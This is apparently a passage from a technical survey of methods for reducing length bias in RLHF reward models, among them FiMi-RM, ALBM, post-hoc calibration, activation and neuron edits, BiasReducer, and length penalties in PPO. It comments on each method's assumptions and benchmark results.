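ODIN's correlation loss measures only linear trends between length and reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose FiMi-RM, a three-stage method that uses a small network to learn the shape of the relationship.

In the warm-up stage, an ordinary reward model learns from the preference data and picks up whatever length bias the data encourage. In the fitting stage, the reward model stays fixed while a second network with about 6,400 parameters learns to predict its scores from the token count alone. Training maximizes the correlation between these predictions, $f(\mathrm{len})$, and the reward model's scores.

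In the debiasing stage, the two models take turns, switching every eight steps. The reward model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\mathrm{len})\big)\big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Then the fitting network updates its curve to the changed scores. Without these updates, the reward model could become uncorrelated with the old curve while following a new one.

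An ideal fitting network would learn the average reward at each length, and its correlation with the scores would be

$$\max_f \rho\big(r, f(\mathrm{len})\big) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid \mathrm{len}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}$$

This is zero only if the average reward is the same at every length, which rules out the U-shaped bias that ODIN's loss would not penalize. But the average is taken over different prompts, so the longer answer to each prompt could in principle still get a higher reward.

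The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and sometimes falls slightly. An early version of the paper instead described three phases, with linear growth for short answers, slower growth for medium ones and erratic behavior for long ones. The plots cover answers of up to about 300 tokens, so they don't show what happens at 1,000. The curve also doesn't measure only bias, because a token count doesn't distinguish useful content from padding.

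Zhao and colleagues tested the method on dialogue comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used each reward model for best-of-8 selection and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table shows their results for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with length-controlled win rates measured against the starting model.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer was longer | Accuracy when it was shorter | Best-of-8: win rate (tokens) | DPO: win rate (tokens) |
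|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.72% | 56.88% | 68.25 (148) | 58.56 (254) |
| Length penalty | 79.76% | 59.01% | 69.22 (144) | 57.67 (227) |
| ODIN | 78.61% | 59.50% | 71.38 (115) | 58.91 (244) |
| FiMi-RM | 73.60% | 65.70% | 72.59 (125) | 62.17 (174) |

FiMi-RM narrowed the accuracy gap from 24 points to 8, while ODIN narrowed it only to 19. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 59% of the test pairs whose answers differed in length. The split accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer in 65% of these pairs, ODIN in 63% and FiMi-RM in 58%. So FiMi-RM picked the longer answer about as often as annotators did, even though its penalty pools across prompts.

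With DPO, the raw win rate, which does not control for length, also rose from 61.7% with the ordinary reward model to 67.3% with FiMi-RM, although answers were 31% shorter. A judge that favors long answers would have reduced this gain, so the improvement probably reflects better answers. On Gemma2-9B, another open model, the raw win rate rose less, by about 2 points for both best-of-8 selection and DPO.

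It is less clear that the curved shape of the bias matters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the fitting network with a straight line, the length-controlled win rate in best-of-8 selection fell only from 72.59% to 71.67%. The difference is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate on 805 instructions, about 1.6 points. Two other flexible networks did slightly worse than the straight line, and a polynomial did worse than no correction at all.

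The straight-line version also sheds light on ODIN. Stretching or shifting a variable doesn't change the size of its correlation with another, so

$$\big|\rho(r,\; a \cdot \mathrm{len} + b)\big| = \big|\rho(r, \mathrm{len})\big|$$

for any nonzero slope $a$. With a straight line, FiMi-RM therefore applies the same penalty as ODIN's quality head, but without a length head. It did about as well as ODIN in best-of-8 selection, at 71.67% against 71.38%. On this dataset, at least, the length head seems to have added little. The staged training may have helped the straight-line version, so this isn't a clean comparison.

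### Letting the prompt decide how much length matters

Removing length from the reward assumes that it should matter equally little for every prompt. Bu and colleagues object that a person who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old probably wants more detail than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. Their method, called ALBM, keeps ODIN's two heads and adds another that reads only the prompt. This third head produces a weight $w(x)$ for the length score:

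$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

The final ranking loss uses this combined reward. Each of the two original heads also has its own ranking loss, along with ODIN's correlation and orthogonality losses. The policy trains on the combined reward, so the length score is still used. The reward model has to infer from the prompt how much length matters, whereas in Cai and colleagues' response-conditioned training, the instruction can state the desired length.

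Bu and colleagues compared the methods on WebGPT, using Vicuna-7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Errors when the preferred answer was longer | Errors when it was shorter | Average length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

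On WebGPT, ODIN overcorrected. It lost more than four points of accuracy and made more errors when the preferred answer was longer than when it was shorter, the reverse of its behavior on OpenAssistant. This may be because WebGPT's questions call for answers of more similar length than OpenAssistant's prompts do. The correlation with length across prompts would then be closer to the correlation within each prompt, so the same penalty would more strongly affect the choice between two answers.

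ALBM recovered the lost accuracy, but its near-zero correlation is again misleading, because it was still much more accurate when the preferred answer was longer. Bu and colleagues would regard some of that difference as legitimate, because they call a prompt "length-sensitive" if the annotator chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" if the annotator chose the shorter one. But the annotator's choice doesn't establish what length the prompt required. If an annotator picked the longer answer to a simple factual question because the shorter one was wrong, the question would still count as length-sensitive.

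Bu and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test. They took questions from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and changed the lengths of the answers. They then measured how much a reward model's accuracy depended on whether the preferred or the rejected answer had been lengthened. ALBM's dependence on length varied across the forums much as the correlation between length and human ratings did, while ODIN's dependence was lower.

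GPT-4o preferred the policy trained by PPO with ALBM to the one trained with the ordinary reward model on 37% of prompts and preferred the ordinary policy on 28%, with ties on the rest. The ALBM policy's answers were also 13% shorter, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain its lead. The ODIN policy won against the ordinary policy on 28% of prompts and lost on 31%. Bu and colleagues count this as a loss for ODIN, but its answers were 21% shorter and the comparison didn't control for length, so the almost even result doesn't show that its answers were worse at equal length.

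The gain in reward-model accuracy also depends on the setting. ALBM was more accurate than ODIN in all five combinations of dataset and base model that Bu and colleagues tested, but more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only two. Because the length score is part of the reward, a policy can still increase its reward by writing longer answers wherever $w(x)$ is positive. If the prompt head overestimates how much detail a question needs, the policy will learn to exploit that error.

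### What identifiability guarantees assume

None of these methods comes with a proof that the quality score is free of length bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a reward model can recover the features of a text that don't depend on a known source of bias. The authors assume that hidden variables $Z$ generate each prompt and answer, and divide these variables into spurious variables $Z_S$, which depend on a measured attribute $S$ such as length, and bias-free variables $Z_C$, which are independent of $S$.

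Hidden variables are identifiable if the observed data determine them. The proof shows that the data determine $Z_C$ up to an invertible transformation, which may rename or mix the variables within $Z_C$ but loses no information and adds nothing from $Z_S$. Its two main assumptions are that no two settings of the hidden variables produce the same text, and that $S$ affects the spurious variables strongly enough that any event that depends on them has different probabilities under at least two values of $S$. The learned model must also match the true distribution of the data, which a real model can only approximate.

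In practice, Ng and colleagues train an encoder that compresses text into estimates of both groups and a decoder that reconstructs the text. Simplifying slightly, the loss is

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat{Z} \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, p(\hat{Z} \mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat{Z}_C, S)$$

The KL term keeps the estimates $\hat{Z}$ close to the distribution expected given $S$. HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) measures dependence and can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. A second network then learns a reward from $\hat{Z}_C$ alone.

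If all the assumptions hold, the result is stronger than ODIN's zero correlation, because $Z_C$ is fully independent of $S$. But that independence can exclude part of quality. Complete answers tend to be longer, so if $S$ is length, completeness depends on $S$ and is grouped with the spurious variables. A reward model that satisfied the theorem exactly would ignore completeness. Ignoring everything that depends on $S$ may be acceptable when $S$ is sycophancy or irrelevant keywords, but when $S$ is length, it could mean discarding much of what people value.

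Ng and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't require anyone to measure the bias. It uses differences between annotators, and it assumes that:

- each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus random noise;
- the hidden variables and the annotators' weights vary enough to tell the variables apart;
- every annotator cares about all the bias-free variables;
- no spurious variable influences every annotator.

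The last assumption is the most doubtful when the spurious factor is length. If all annotators prefer long answers to some degree, the method can't distinguish that preference from a value they share, and would keep it in the reward. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that this is unavoidable for any spurious factor that every annotator uses.

On synthetic data, where the true variables were known, the estimated and true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. On text, Ng and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a phrase of agreement mostly to preferred answers in training, then changing how often it appeared with them in the test data. The method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model built on the same small language model. In a similar test with product reviews, where mentions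 of color or size predicted the label in training, the lowest accuracies were 60% and 31%. Both tests used planted biases unrelated to quality. Neither tested length bias, which is much harder to separate from useful content.

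## Correcting the scores of a trained reward model

Many developers use a reward model trained by someone else. Retraining it to remove length bias would take new preference data and computing time, but they can instead correct the scores it produces. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the bias from the scores and subtracts it. Other researchers edit the model's activations or weights.

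### Estimating the bias from finished scores

Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length $\ell$ in characters:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

The difference between two scores is then the difference in quality plus $b(\ell_1) - b(\ell_2)$. A developer can estimate the second term from the lengths and scores of a large batch of answers, without human labels.

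The simpler of Huang and colleagues' two estimators is a local average, which estimates the bias at a given length as the average score of all answers within $d$ characters of that length. They set $d$ to the average difference in length between paired answers, and they leave a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers fall within that distance.

Suppose the only answers near 600 characters have lengths of 450, 600 and 750 and scores of 1.0, 1.6 and 1.4, which average 1.33. Answers near 1,400 characters average 2.1. Subtracting the average for its length gives the 600-character answer a corrected score of $1.6 - 1.33 = 0.27$. A 1,400-character answer to the same prompt with a score of 2.0 gets a corrected score of $2.0 - 2.1 = -0.10$. The longer answer was 0.4 ahead before the correction and is 0.37 behind after it.

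It's hard to choose a good $d$. A narrow window contains few answers, so the average is noisy, while a wide one mixes answers with different amounts of bias. The second estimator, locally weighted regression, is less sensitive to this choice. It works as follows:

1. For each answer, find the fraction $f$ of the batch that is closest to it in length.
2. Give each of these neighbors the weight $\big(1 - (d_{ij}/d_i)^3\big)^3$, where $d_{ij}$ is its difference in length from the answer and $d_i$ is the difference for the farthest neighbor.
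3. Fit a straight line to the neighbors' scores using these weights, and take the line's value at the answer's own length.
4. Reduce the weight of answers whose scores lie far from the fitted curve, and fit again. An answer more than six times as far away as the median answer gets no weight. Huang and colleagues do this three times.
5. Subtract the final fitted value from the answer's score.

In the small case, let the farthest neighbors be 300 and 900 characters long. Their weight is zero, the answers of 450 and 750 characters have a weight of 0.67, and the 600-character answer has a weight of 1. Since the lengths are symmetric around 600, the line's value there is the weighted average of the scores:

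$$\frac{0.67 \times 1.0 + 1 \times 1.6 + 0.67 \times 1.4}{0.67 + 1 + 0.67} \approx 1.37$$

Before the reweighting in step 4, the corrected score is therefore 0.23 instead of 0.27. The whole procedure takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers.

The method also works for a judge that compares two answers. If the judge gives one answer a 70% chance of being better, the inverse of the logistic function turns that probability into a score gap of 0.85. The regression then predicts the gap from the difference in length. Unlike the length-controlled win rate, the method doesn't require knowing which model wrote each answer.

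### What the calibration assumes about quality

The method rests on three assumptions. There must be enough answers at nearly every length, and the bias must change slowly with length, so that an answer's neighbors have about the same bias. The third assumption is much stronger:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) \mid \ell_1, \ell_2\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every pair of lengths}$$

If one answer has 200 characters and the other has 2,000, the longer one must be no better or worse on average. This is implausible for many kinds of prompt, because complete answers are usually longer. Let $q(\ell)$ be the average true quality of answers of length $\ell$. The average score at that length is $q(\ell) + b(\ell)$, and subtracting it leaves

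$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell] = r^*(x,y) - q(\ell)$$

The calibration therefore removes both the bias and every difference in quality that length predicts. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the curve is due to each. In the small case, the averages at the two lengths differ by 0.77. If better content accounts for 0.5 of that, only 0.27 is bias, and the 1,400-character answer should still win by 0.13, but the calibration makes it lose.

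Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example if every prompt asks for the most concise answer. They multiply the correction by a constant $\gamma$, where 0 leaves the scores unchanged and 1 applies the full correction. But a developer needs outside information about quality to choose $\gamma$. The constant also rescales the whole curve, so it can't preserve a preference for 1,000 characters over 200 while removing a preference for 3,000 over 1,000.

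The assumption fails on RewardBench, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues used for their first test. Always picking the shorter answer gives the right choice 60% of the time there, and 90% of the time in the category of difficult chat prompts. The average accuracy gain was largest at $\gamma = 1.4$, which goes beyond removing the correlation between score and length and makes the reward models favor short answers.

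### Benchmark and training results

The RewardBench test covered 33 reward models and 2,985 pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues compared the regression-based calibration with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. The regression raised the benchmark score by 2.93 points on average, and a variant that applied the fixed penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11. That variant lowered the scores of only four models, by at most about one point. The mean absolute correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The fixed penalty alone reduced it only to 0.209, partly because it made some reward models favor short answers.

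The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any shift toward shorter answers raises accuracy on a benchmark where the shorter answer is usually right. The combined variant's advantage is puzzling. A local straight-line fit reproduces a linear penalty exactly, so the regression should cancel the penalty and leave the corrected scores unchanged. An implementation detail probably explains the difference.

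A fixed penalty doesn't suit all reward models because their scores are on very different scales. In the tests by Fein and colleagues on the newer benchmark RewardBench 2, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers was 0.005 for the DeBERTa model and 20.2 for one of the Skywork models. A penalty of 0.5 for 500 extra characters would far exceed the first gap and hardly affect the second. The regression calibration adapts to each model's scale by estimating the curve from that model's own scores. When Huang and colleagues used eight length-biased reward models as judges on AlpacaEval, gameability was 9% to 12% with the regression and 12% to 38% with the fixed penalty.

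They also tested whether calibrated scores make better training data. For each of 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers from the policy, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO. Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.0% with one reward model's original scores, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with the calibration. For Gemma 2 9B and another reward model, the rates were 62.8%, 67.5% and 69.5%. The fixed penalty alone produced most of the improvement. The calibration's lead over it was about two points, not much more than the sampling error on 805 instructions. The calibration also shortened the answers by about 24% in both cases.

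That lead didn't appear in a later comparison. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained the same two policies on answers to the same prompts, with FsfairX and a small version of GRM as the reward models. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, followed by the raw one:

| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Calibration |
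|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 37.8 / 49.7 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 43.1 / 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 37.5 / 47.5 | 44.5 / 40.2 | 39.8 / 47.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 55.3 / 58.6 | 61.0 / 54.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 58.8 / 57.2 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 59.9 / 55.6 |

The fixed penalty had the higher length-controlled win rate in all four combinations, but by less than a point in two of them. With GRM, it also lowered the raw win rate far more than the other correction did. Both corrections usually lowered the raw rate, as expected when answers get shorter and the judge favors longer ones. The raw rate can't show whether the shorter answers also left out something useful.

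### Calibrated scores in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection compares answers to a single prompt, so only the correlation within prompts matters. Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration in this setting with the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' math experiment. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The researchers fit the calibration on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on 512 others. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they fit it on 512 questions and tested it on 807.

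On AlpacaEval, the calibration almost eliminated the pooled correlation but left the within-prompt correlation about as large on average as before. The table, with figures from Fein and colleagues, gives the results for each model before and after calibration:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Best-of-64 accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
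| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

For the four newer models, the correlation grew in magnitude in seven of eight cases. It became negative on AlpacaEval and positive on GSM8K, probably because of differences between prompts. AlpacaEval prompts that call for long answers may also tend to get higher scores, which would make the fitted curve rise with length. Subtracting the curve would then lower the scores of longer answers to every prompt. On GSM8K, harder problems need longer solutions and produce more errors, so the curve would fall with length, and subtracting it would raise the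 scores of longer solutions.

Accuracy changed by a large amount only for the Allen Institute model, where it fell by 3.6 points. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the answers selected with calibrated scores to those selected with the originals. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 48.2% to 51.2% across the five models, so calibration made little difference to quality on that benchmark.

The calibration worked as intended on DeBERTa, the one model that strongly preferred longer answers to the same prompt. Such a preference may also explain why the calibration helped in DPO, because both reward models Huang and colleagues used there were among the eight in which they had found severe length bias. Calibrating a newer model is riskier, because its pooled curve may reflect differences between prompts more than a preference for length.

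Calibration can overcorrect even a strongly biased model. Shinoda and colleagues tested FsfairX on RM-Bench, where the better answer is the more elaborately styled one in the Easy split and the plainer one in the Hard split. Calibration lowered accuracy on the Easy split from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised it on the Hard split from 49.8% to 80.1%, so the model became more accurate on the Hard split than on the Easy one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The bias also reversed when FsfairX labeled the DPO data, where the longer answer was the preferred one in 63% of pairs with the original scores and in 42% with the calibrated ones. Calibrated GRM was much better balanced, with 69.5% accuracy on the Easy split and 67.0% on the Hard split.

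### Removing a length direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation of an answer instead of its final score. They take the vector $h$ that the model computes after reading the last token, just before it produces a score. To find how this vector represents verbosity, they use a linear probe, which is a direction in the space of activations. They average $h$ over wordy correct solutions to math problems, subtract the average over concise correct solutions to the same problems, and scale the difference to length one. If $p$ is the resulting direction, the edited vector is

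$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes everything that lies along $p$. In a reward model with a linear output layer, whose score is $w^\top h$ plus a constant, the score changes by

$$w^\top h' - w^\top h = -\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The factor $p^\top h$ measures the answer's verbosity as the model represents it, and $w^\top p$ is the reward the model gives for verbosity. If these are 3 and 0.2, the edit lowers the score by 0.6, and if $w^\top p$ is −0.2 instead, the edit raises it by 0.6. The same edit can therefore correct a model that favors long answers or one that penalizes them.

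Both kinds of model occurred in the math test, which pairs each incorrect solution with either a concise or a wordy correct one. The table gives the results before and after the edit:

| Reward model | Picked the concise correct solution | Picked the wordy correct solution | Best-of-64 accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
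| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

The edit closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models. DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy solutions fell to about chance, so its earlier success had come almost entirely from their length. In best-of-64 selection, the mean absolute within-prompt correlation on GSM8K fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

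For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new probes by contrasting the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. The mean absolute within-prompt correlation fell from 0.103 to 0.035. A judge preferred the edited model's selections for four of the five reward models, with length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For the Allen Institute model, the rate was 46.2%. One possible reason is that the researchers did not hold content fixed when choosing the longest and shortest answers. If the longest answers were also the most complete, the probe would partly capture completeness, and removing it would discard useful information.

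The probe probably did better than the calibration because it compares answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cancel out. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the people who criticized the calibration had a competing method. But Shinoda and colleagues also found overcorrection, using other reward models and benchmarks.

On RewardBench 2, the edit lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest drops were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for the Allen Institute model. The pooled correlation with length there fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for the Allen Institute model. That increase is consistent with the math results, where the edit reduced this model's penalty on wordy answers. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would conclude that the edit made the bias worse.

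One direction doesn't always contain all the information about length. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' activations to tell wordy solutions from concise ones, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed the best direction, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for the Allen Institute model, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the smallest Skywork model.

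### Fixing individual neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the computation, on individual neurons. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they measure the correlation between each neuron's activation after the last token and the answer's length, then select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. They repeat this for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples. This amounts to estimating a controlled direct effect, with the neurons as the mediator.

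They tuned the number of neurons separately for each reward model and each of the five features. They selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). Most neurons that tracked these features were in the early layers. Those that tracked length were mainly in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.

The neuron edit hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench, which rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that the edit avoids a trade-off they found with calibration. Calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0% when the preferred answer was shorter, but lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% when the preferred answer was longer. The neuron edit raised accuracy in both cases, but only by about a tenth of a point.

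FsfairX may show no trade-off because the edit had so little effect on it. In the DPO data, the share of pairs in which FsfairX preferred the longer answer went from 63.2% to 63.4%. For GRM, the share fell modestly, from 54.9% to 51.7%.

DPO with the edited reward models nevertheless gave higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and higher raw win rates in three. The average answer length changed by no more than about 2%. The gains with FsfairX can't be explained by a weaker preference for length, because that preference didn't weaken. The edits for other features might have helped, but the raw gains of 1.5 and 2.0 points are small enough to be partly sampling error.

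### Editing the output layer for each dataset

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change only the weights $w$ of the reward model's output layer. They cover seven attributes, including length, verbosity, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and choose which to correct for each new dataset.

The first step is to build a detector for each attribute. Liu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector of activations using a small number of active features. They reserve one feature per attribute. The length feature has to track natural differences in length between preferred and rejected answers, and also has to respond in the right direction when someone lengthens or shortens an answer. If $z_a(h)$ is the detector's output for attribute $a$, the direction of the edit is its covariance with the activations, and the new weights are

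$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}\big(h, z_a(h)\big), \qquad w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

When $\lambda = 1$, $w'^\top C_a$ is zero, so the edited score has no covariance with the detector's output on the data used for the edit. If $C_a$ pointed in the same direction as Fein and colleagues' probe, this would be the same edit as theirs, applied to the weights instead of the activations. But Liu and colleagues compute the covariance across prompts, so length can still affect the scores of responses to the same prompt.

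For each attribute, they choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the original scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking requires no human labels. In the main version, they then combine edits for up to four attributes.

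Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard split of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for superficial preferences. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on a set of human votes that Liu and colleagues selected themselves. In every pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter chose the shorter one. Always picking the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, so the gain shows that the edit weakened the preference for long, heavily formatted answers but doesn't show that the reward model judges content better. The limit on lost accuracy during tuning partly protects against overcorrection.

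When Liu and colleagues edited the weights along the autoencoder's own direction for each attribute, accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points for the single-edit version with the covariance direction. So a feature that represents length well is not necessarily a good guide to removing length from the score.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came from a Mistral-based reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10:

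| Policy | Mean words: before training, original reward, edited reward | Quality: before training, original reward, edited reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 274, 331, 285 | 4.24, 4.29, 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 301, 318, 291 | 3.85, 4.02, 4.01 |

The edit prevented most of Qwen's growth in length and all of Llama's, with no real loss of rated quality. Llama's rated quality improved over the starting model by about the same amount with either reward, so the extra words from the original reward did not raise its rating. Qwen's higher rating with the edited reward is less certain, because it depends on one judge, and Soumik found that an earlier version of that judge, Claude Sonnet 4, slightly favored shorter answers.

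## Length penalties and limits during reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave a biased reward model unchanged and discourage long answers while the policy trains. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. Researchers have also capped the reward, increased the KL penalty and dropped the longest answers from training.

### Penalties, clipping and omission

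In the table, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are moving averages of the mean and standard deviation of rewards in recent batches.

| Method | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|
| Linear penalty | $r - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$ |
| Deviation-scaled penalty | $r + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$ |
| Reward scaling | $(r - \mu)/\sigma$ |
| Reward clipping | $r$, but never above $c$ or below $-c$ |
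| Stronger KL penalty | $r$, with a larger $\beta$ |
| Omission | $r$, with other answers from the batch in place of overlong ones |

Singhal and colleagues used the deviation-scaled penalty and set $N$ to the starting model's average answer length, which was 100 tokens on WebGPT. A 100-token answer keeps its score, a 200-token answer loses one standard deviation, and a 50-token answer gains half a standard deviation.

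Reward clipping discourages padding without a length term by capping the reward at $c$. Once a score reaches $c$, neither padding nor a better explanation can raise it. With $c = 2$, answers that score 2.4 and 3.0 before clipping both get a reward of 2.

A stronger KL penalty also weakens preferences for length and quality alike. In the simplified WebGPT case, where the reward model has learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.12 lowers the optimal policy's share of long answers from 99.7% to 87%. The same change would weaken a preference for correct answers just as much if the score gap were the same.

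The KL penalty also changes the effect of a length penalty. With a linear penalty, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)/\beta}$$

so what matters is the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.01$, 100 extra tokens divide an answer's weight by about 22,000. If $\beta = 0.02$, they divide it by only 148. A developer who doubles $\beta$ to shorten answers therefore weakens the length penalty unless $\alpha$ doubles too.

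### Why one coefficient doesn't suit two reward models

Suppose two reward models rank all answers identically, but model B's scores are ten times as large as model A's. The table shows how 100 extra tokens change the reward:

| Extra text and penalty per token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Useful detail, no penalty | +0.8 | +8.0 |
| Padding, no penalty | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Useful detail, 0.005 | +0.3 | +7.5 |
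| Padding, 0.005 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Useful detail, 0.05 | −4.2 | +3.0 |
| Padding, 0.05 | −4.7 | −2.0 |

A penalty of 0.005 works for model A because adding detail still increases the net reward but padding doesn't. With model B, the same penalty would be too small to stop the policy from padding. The penalty that works for model B would teach a policy trained on model A to write as little as possible. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma$, or multiplying the penalty by $\sigma$, solves this problem because $\sigma$ is also ten times as large for model B.

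Clipping limits don't transfer between datasets either. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the average reward after ordinary PPO was 0.25 on WebGPT and 5.50 on RLCD. A limit of 4 would probably affect few answers on WebGPT and most on RLCD.

### What happened in PPO

Singhal and colleagues tested four of these methods on Llama-7B. Their stronger KL penalty was three times the usual one, and their omission limit was 24 tokens above $N$. Each cell gives the average length in tokens, the win rate against standard PPO and the average reward:

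| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42%, −0.45 | 203, 42%, 0.05 | 59, 37%, 4.40 |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50%, 0.25 | 257, 50%, 0.74 | 94, 50%, 5.50 |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49%, −0.05 | 249, 46%, 0.40 | 82, 41%, 5.00 |
| Deviation-scaled penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44%, 5.20 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45%, −0.06 | 250, 45%, 0.30 | 97, 43%, 5.20 |
| Omission | 127, 48%, −0.13 | failed | failed |

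In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues also tried penalizing only the tokens beyond a threshold and saw similar failures. They found that stricter limits generally made convergence harder. All the successful runs still produced longer answers than the starting model. Most produced shorter answers than standard PPO, but on RLCD the run with a stronger KL penalty produced slightly longer ones.

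The reward fell in every successful run, but that alone isn't a bad sign, because the reward model scored long answers too highly. On WebGPT, reward scaling cut the average answer length by 44% and lowered the win rate by only one point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On RLCD, all three successful methods lowered the win rate by at least six points. The judges may favor long answers, which would make the shorter ones look somewhat worse than they were.

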